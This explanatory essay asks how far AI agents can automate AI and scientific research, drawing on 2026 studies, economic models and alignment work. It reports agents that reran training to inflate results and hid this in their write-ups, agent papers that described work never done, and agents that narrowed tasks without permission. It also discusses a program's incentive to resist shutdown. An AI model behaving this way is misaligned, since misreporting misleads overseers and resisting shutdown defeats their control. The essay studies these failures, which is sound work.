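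The Decoder reports a related worry from Gowers. If fewer people spend years acquiring deep expertise, the literature could grow enormously within a decade or two, with no human community left that understands it. A new concept in a correct proof could then go unnoticed because nobody had the time or training to recognise it.

In a footnote to his remarks on the unit distance disproof, Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, forming definitions and asking interesting questions. The results of 2026 give this guess some support, because the models that found the proofs also helped to shorten and explain them. Choosing which steps of a proof to combine into a reusable lemma is a small part of building a theory.

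## What this means for automated research

The AI proofs of 2026 mostly combined or extended known techniques. AI companies hope that agents can also automate research on AI itself, by choosing hypotheses, running experiments and writing up the results with little human help. Even models that can only recombine existing concepts might considerably speed up this work, because some important advances in AI came from applying a known method to a new task.

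One such advance is Muon, a rule for updating a network's weights during training. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, describes its effect on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024 Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. It uses the Newton–Schulz method, a technique for working with matrices that dates from the 1930s. Suppose an update would change the network strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and let s be its strength in one direction. The simplest form of the method repeatedly replaces s with

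1.5s − 0.5s³.

A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, so after enough steps the update is about equally strong in every direction.

The post describes Muon, which people developed, as one of the deep contributions to the speedrun. AI systems helped with four later improvements. In a separate project, an AI system improved code used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, by more than 15% over the best human version. The engineers who set the task said the system's strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed.

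If Gangloff is right that recombination cannot supply a new kind of object, a system that can only recombine concepts could not introduce one that its field was missing. It might find many ways to raise a test score without recognising that the test measures the wrong thing. It would also have to choose among an enormous number of possible combinations.

### Weitzman's model of growth

The economist Martin Weitzman modelled the effect of this abundance in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, researchers make new ideas by crossing old ones, as plant breeders cross varieties. N ideas can form

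N(N − 1) ÷ 2

pairs, so 10 ideas form 45 pairs and 20 ideas form 190. Some pairs yield a new idea, which researchers can then pair with all the others.

Suppose one in a hundred pairs of ideas yields a new idea. A thousand ideas form about 500,000 pairs, which yield about 5,000 new ideas. The resulting 6,000 ideas form about 18 million pairs. If researchers can test only 500,000 pairs a year, they can test every pair in the first year but fewer than 3% of the new ones in the second. From then on, they gain about 5,000 ideas a year, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman concluded that a society's capacity to develop promising ideas limits its growth in the long run, because the supply of possible ideas grows much faster than that capacity.

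Language models make it much cheaper to pair concepts and give each pair a first assessment. A million concepts form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. At one cent per pair, examining them all with a model costs 5 billion dollars. If a filter first keeps only one pair in 10,000, the model examines 50 million pairs for 500,000 dollars. The filter has to be extremely cheap, since even a ten-thousandth of a cent per pair would add another 500,000 dollars.

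Testing the ideas that the model approves would take far more work than judging them, even if the model's judgements seemed excellent. Suppose 50 of the 50 million remaining pairs contain a valuable idea, and the model recognises 90% of these and wrongly approves only one in a thousand of the others. It would approve 45 valuable ideas and about 50,000 worthless ones. In Si and colleagues' experiment, researchers needed an average of 103 hours to carry out an idea. At that rate, testing the approved ideas would take one person nearly 2,600 years of full-time work.

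### Gwern's daydreaming loop

*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern, describes a way to search through pairs of concepts in the background. Gwern wrote the essay before the mathematical results of 2026, and it tries to explain why language models had not yet made a breakthrough. People keep thinking when they have no particular task, and they may see a connection between facts years after learning them. A language model normally works only when someone prompts it.

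In Gwern's loop, software picks two random items from a memory of facts and ideas. A language model prompted to act as a generator looks for deep, non-obvious connections between them, including analogies, the same problem appearing in different fields, and revealing contradictions. A critic, a model with a different prompt, rates the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The software adds the best results to the memory, so later rounds can pair them with other items.

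The loop could in principle pair animal breeding with Malthus's essay on population. With a million items in memory, the chance of picking that pair in any one round is about 1 in 500 billion. The loop can also build combinations of three or more items by storing a promising pair and adding to it later. It would miss a combination whose pairs all look dull, but Gwern suspects these are too rare to be worth searching for.

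Gwern guesses that daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as a model's ordinary work, based on how much background thinking people seem to do. A company that spends a million dollars on ordinary work would then spend up to 20 million on daydreaming. At a cent a pair, 20 million dollars would cover 2 billion pairs, or 0.4% of the pairs that a million concepts form. Gwern doubts that many users would pay so much for an occasional insight. But AI companies might pay it and use the results to train cheaper models.

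A filter would reduce the computation needed, but Gwern warns that the most important connections may be the ones that seem least likely beforehand. Uzzi and colleagues found that the most successful papers added a few unusual pairs to a conventional base, so a filter that kept moderately unusual pairs might lose less than Gwern fears.

Gwern also cites a 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which innovation continues steadily even though people find the easiest ideas first. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the value of each combination is random, with an average of 1, and each extra point of value makes a combination about 2.7 times rarer. The best of K combinations then has a value of roughly the natural logarithm of K. For all pairs of a million concepts, this is about 27. Doubling the number of concepts quadruples the number of pairs but raises the best value only to about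 28. If combinations can be any size, N concepts form 2ᴺ combinations and the best value is about 0.69N, so doubling the number of concepts doubles the best value.

This result assumes that someone can find the best combination. A hundred concepts form about 10³⁰ combinations, far more than any loop could examine. Gwern relies on the critic to make the search practical, arguing that recognising a good idea is easier than having one. But ratings of research ideas have poorly predicted how the ideas turn out. The loop also compounds errors, because an idea that the critic wrongly accepts stays in memory and can form a million new pairs.

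### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether agents can find a good new idea and make it work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. Each model had to invent a method for the later stage of training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently to be in either model's training data, and the agents had no internet access.

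Neither agent's method came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. For instance, if the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's method would have scored 51.5. The figure rises to 35% if we ignore how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. Training is partly random, so this can make a useless method look effective. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

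SDPO is largely a recombination of two established techniques, self-distillation and policy optimisation. The agents already had the field's concepts, but they failed to find a useful combination or to make one work. This failure therefore doesn't show that models cannot get beyond recombination.

Later tests suggest that much of the difficulty was in implementing the idea. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the best score by partly reconstructing the method, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to reconstruct it, but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. These results all concern one method, and another might have been easier to rediscover.

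### Agents that gave up on their best ideas

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that works with tables can detect that its data have changed since training. The questions contained no hints about promising approaches.

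Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with a computing budget of thousands of dollars. It could delegate work to other agents, keep a research log and request reviews from AI tools. The authors then scored the papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on personas got a 2, and the one on changing data got a 1.

The agents were good at engineering. They repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

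The trouble began when early experiments went badly. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial datasets. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

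The AI reviewers that the agents consulted identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for using the model. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or were unable to move past an early view.

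A new concept often looks bad in its first tests. Einstein and Grossmann rejected nearly correct field equations of general relativity in 1913, and Einstein came back to them two years later. An agent that drops its boldest hypothesis after one weak experiment would rarely make a conceptual breakthrough, however good its first ideas were.

The study included only two papers, too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

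A larger test in the natural sciences gave similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 15 open problems from ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. One was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results become useless. The scientists specified in advance what a successful paper would need to show, and nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem.

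None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, the paper described work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, far more than any other agent, but it was also the judge and may have favoured its own work. The standard was also strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single item.

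The scientists chose the research direction in every case, so the agents did not have to find a question worth asking. Lee and colleagues saw some of the same weaknesses as Kirgis and colleagues. For example, the agents were reluctant to backtrack and tended to narrow the task without permission. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the final papers did not misrepresent their results. Some of the helper agents had misrepresented theirs, but the main agent had been told to check their work and caught the errors.

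### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

Despite these failures, AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but is very uncertain about that share.

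The main evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But the speedup could exceed 1.9 times in the future if AI takes over more of the research.

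Outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

METR's finding is compatible with the failures of unaided agents, because AI at Anthropic mostly assists researchers, who can choose the question, notice when an approach is failing and leave the engineering to the model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

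Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, and METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if it were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by much less. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of Kirgis and colleagues' team, explains this with Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole task. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes

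1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times as fast. If AI does half the work a hundred times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.98. If it does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, the factor is about 9. The remaining human work soon determines the pace, so a small improvement in an agent's judgement could matter more than a large improvement in its coding.

The share of work that agents can do alone is growing but varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

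Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI can already automate a major part of AI research because it writes code and increasingly tests it too. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he cites METR's estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. These rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate is 5 to 66 hours, and that the tasks are well-defined and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do.

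### Why cheap checking matters

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made scientific ideas abundant, while testing them remains slow and expensive. The company calls this the validation bottleneck. An agent can suggest within minutes how to reverse ageing in a cell, but biologists still have to grow the cells. Robotic laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and cannot make cells grow or chemicals react faster.

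Better suggestions can help researchers make the most of limited laboratory time. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and Google's AI co-scientist suggested three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the co-scientist's did. This result is encouraging, although it compares only five drugs and comes from Google itself.

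Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in research facilities for their experiments, and Google DeepMind expects this shortage to get worse as agents produce more hypotheses. A longer list of hypotheses can still be useful if it contains better ones, but only if scientists can identify them.

Mathematics is the main exception, because Lean can easily check a proof. Some tasks in AI research are also easy to check. For example, an agent can time many versions of a piece of code and keep the fastest.

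Most ideas about training are expensive to check. Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to find and test one method, which would cost $6,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. For the same money, a model could examine 600,000 pairs of concepts at a cent each. A method that works on a small network may fail on a large one, and testing it at full size costs far more.

A reliable AI reviewer would make research easier to check. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and human experts also rejected both papers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and the result doesn't show whether AI reviewers can already tell good research from bad. If they can, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents.

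### Conceptual research on alignment

Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Some of this work involves experiments, such as measuring how often a model cheats on a test. Conceptual alignment research is about what it means for a system to have a goal or to deceive someone, and whether a plan for controlling today's models would still work on much more capable ones. Researchers can write some of these ideas mathematically, but a proof checker can't check whether a definition captures what they care about.

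Work on shutting down an AI system shows the difficulty. Suppose a program expects a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone presses its off switch, which gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. One proposed remedy is to give it a compensating reward of 10 when it is switched off. The program then gains nothing by interfering, and a computer could verify the proof of this.

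In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind and found that a program indifferent to being switched off has no reason to keep the switch working. If repairing a loose wire would lower its utility by 0.1, it will leave the wire alone. The proof would be correct, but the definition of a safe program would lack the condition that the program keep its off switch working. Finding that condition took human judgement about what an off switch is for.

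Recombination can produce useful concepts in this field too. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They drew an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception. The concept raised the question of whether a system's own goal matches the one its developers rewarded.

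Evidence on that question arrived slowly. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments with an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The experiments showed that a system can learn a different goal from the intended one, but not whether the agent was searching for ways to achieve its goal, which is part of what makes a mesa-optimiser. Researchers also cannot run such experiments on the systems that worry them most, because those systems do not exist yet.

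If agents improve fastest on work that is easy to check, AI companies may automate work on their models' capabilities sooner than conceptual work on alignment. Agents that inflate their results would widen this gap. Epoch AI could expose the repeated training runs by reading the logs, but there is no similar record to inspect for a persuasive argument about future systems. More human work on alignment could partly compensate, and OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026.

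### How fast automated research might go

Much of the disagreement about pace concerns how far AI can get on tasks that are easy to check. Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster whose question about missing breakthroughs prompted Gwern's essay, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he instead expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

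This is a good reason to expect fast progress in the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, though it is less clear how far the resemblance extends. Understanding AI suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might carry over to the mathematical work of improving models but not to planning a wedding.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks research could accelerate even sooner. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. He writes that simply extending the trend in METR's report would put full self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind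 several times during the investigation.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. He argues that progress in AI depends on data and on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' ideas. If he is right, automating the researchers would speed up progress only until data or computing power ran short.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the study with Kirgis, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They see a growing gap between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that work on checkable tasks could make AI systems much more efficient but is unlikely to lead to explosive progress on its own. Kirgis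 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research.

Rapid progress may not require new concepts. One participant in an online discussion argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly even among people, so a system that used existing concepts very skilfully could still improve itself and surpass human researchers. Muon and SDPO support this view, because both improved AI training with ideas that were already available. The models that Epoch AI tested fell short of this level of skill, since they had the ideas behind SDPO but could not use them well enough. However, models' skill at using known ideas improved quickly in mathematics during 2026.

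Participants in another discussion disagreed about whether models will learn to ask good questions as a by-product of solving hard problems. A model that cannot prove a theorem directly has to look for simpler cases and related problems, and training will reward it when these help. A sceptic replied that useful abilities do not always emerge, since telepathy would help animals a great deal and evolution has not produced it. That reply is weaker here because models can already ask good questions to some extent. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture took the large size of some number fields, which had been a nuisance, and used it to look for counterexamples. But it had a precise problem to return to, unlike the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study. When their first hypotheses failed, those agents had to decide what else would count as an answer, and they chose questions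 that were easier to settle and less worth asking.
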